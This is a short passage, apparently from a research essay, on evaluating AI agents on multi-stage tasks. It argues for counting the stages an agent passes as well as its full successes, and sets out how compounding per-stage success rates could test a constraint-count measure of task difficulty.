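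Researchers should record both how often the agent finishes the whole job and how many stages it passes. In the chains of bugs that Jin and colleagues studied, inherited mistakes greatly reduced the number of bugs fixed but hardly changed how often agents fixed all of them. A test that records only complete successes could miss most of the harm from dependencies.

The count itself needs a similar test. If an agent passes each stage 90% of the time, doubling the number of independent stages from four to eight should lower its success rate from 66% to about 43%. A much smaller drop would be evidence against the scale, unless the agent was repairing its own errors. Equal success rates on two versions of a task that take people the same time but have very different numbers of constraints would also be evidence against it, because human time would have predicted that result and the count would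 have predicted a difference.
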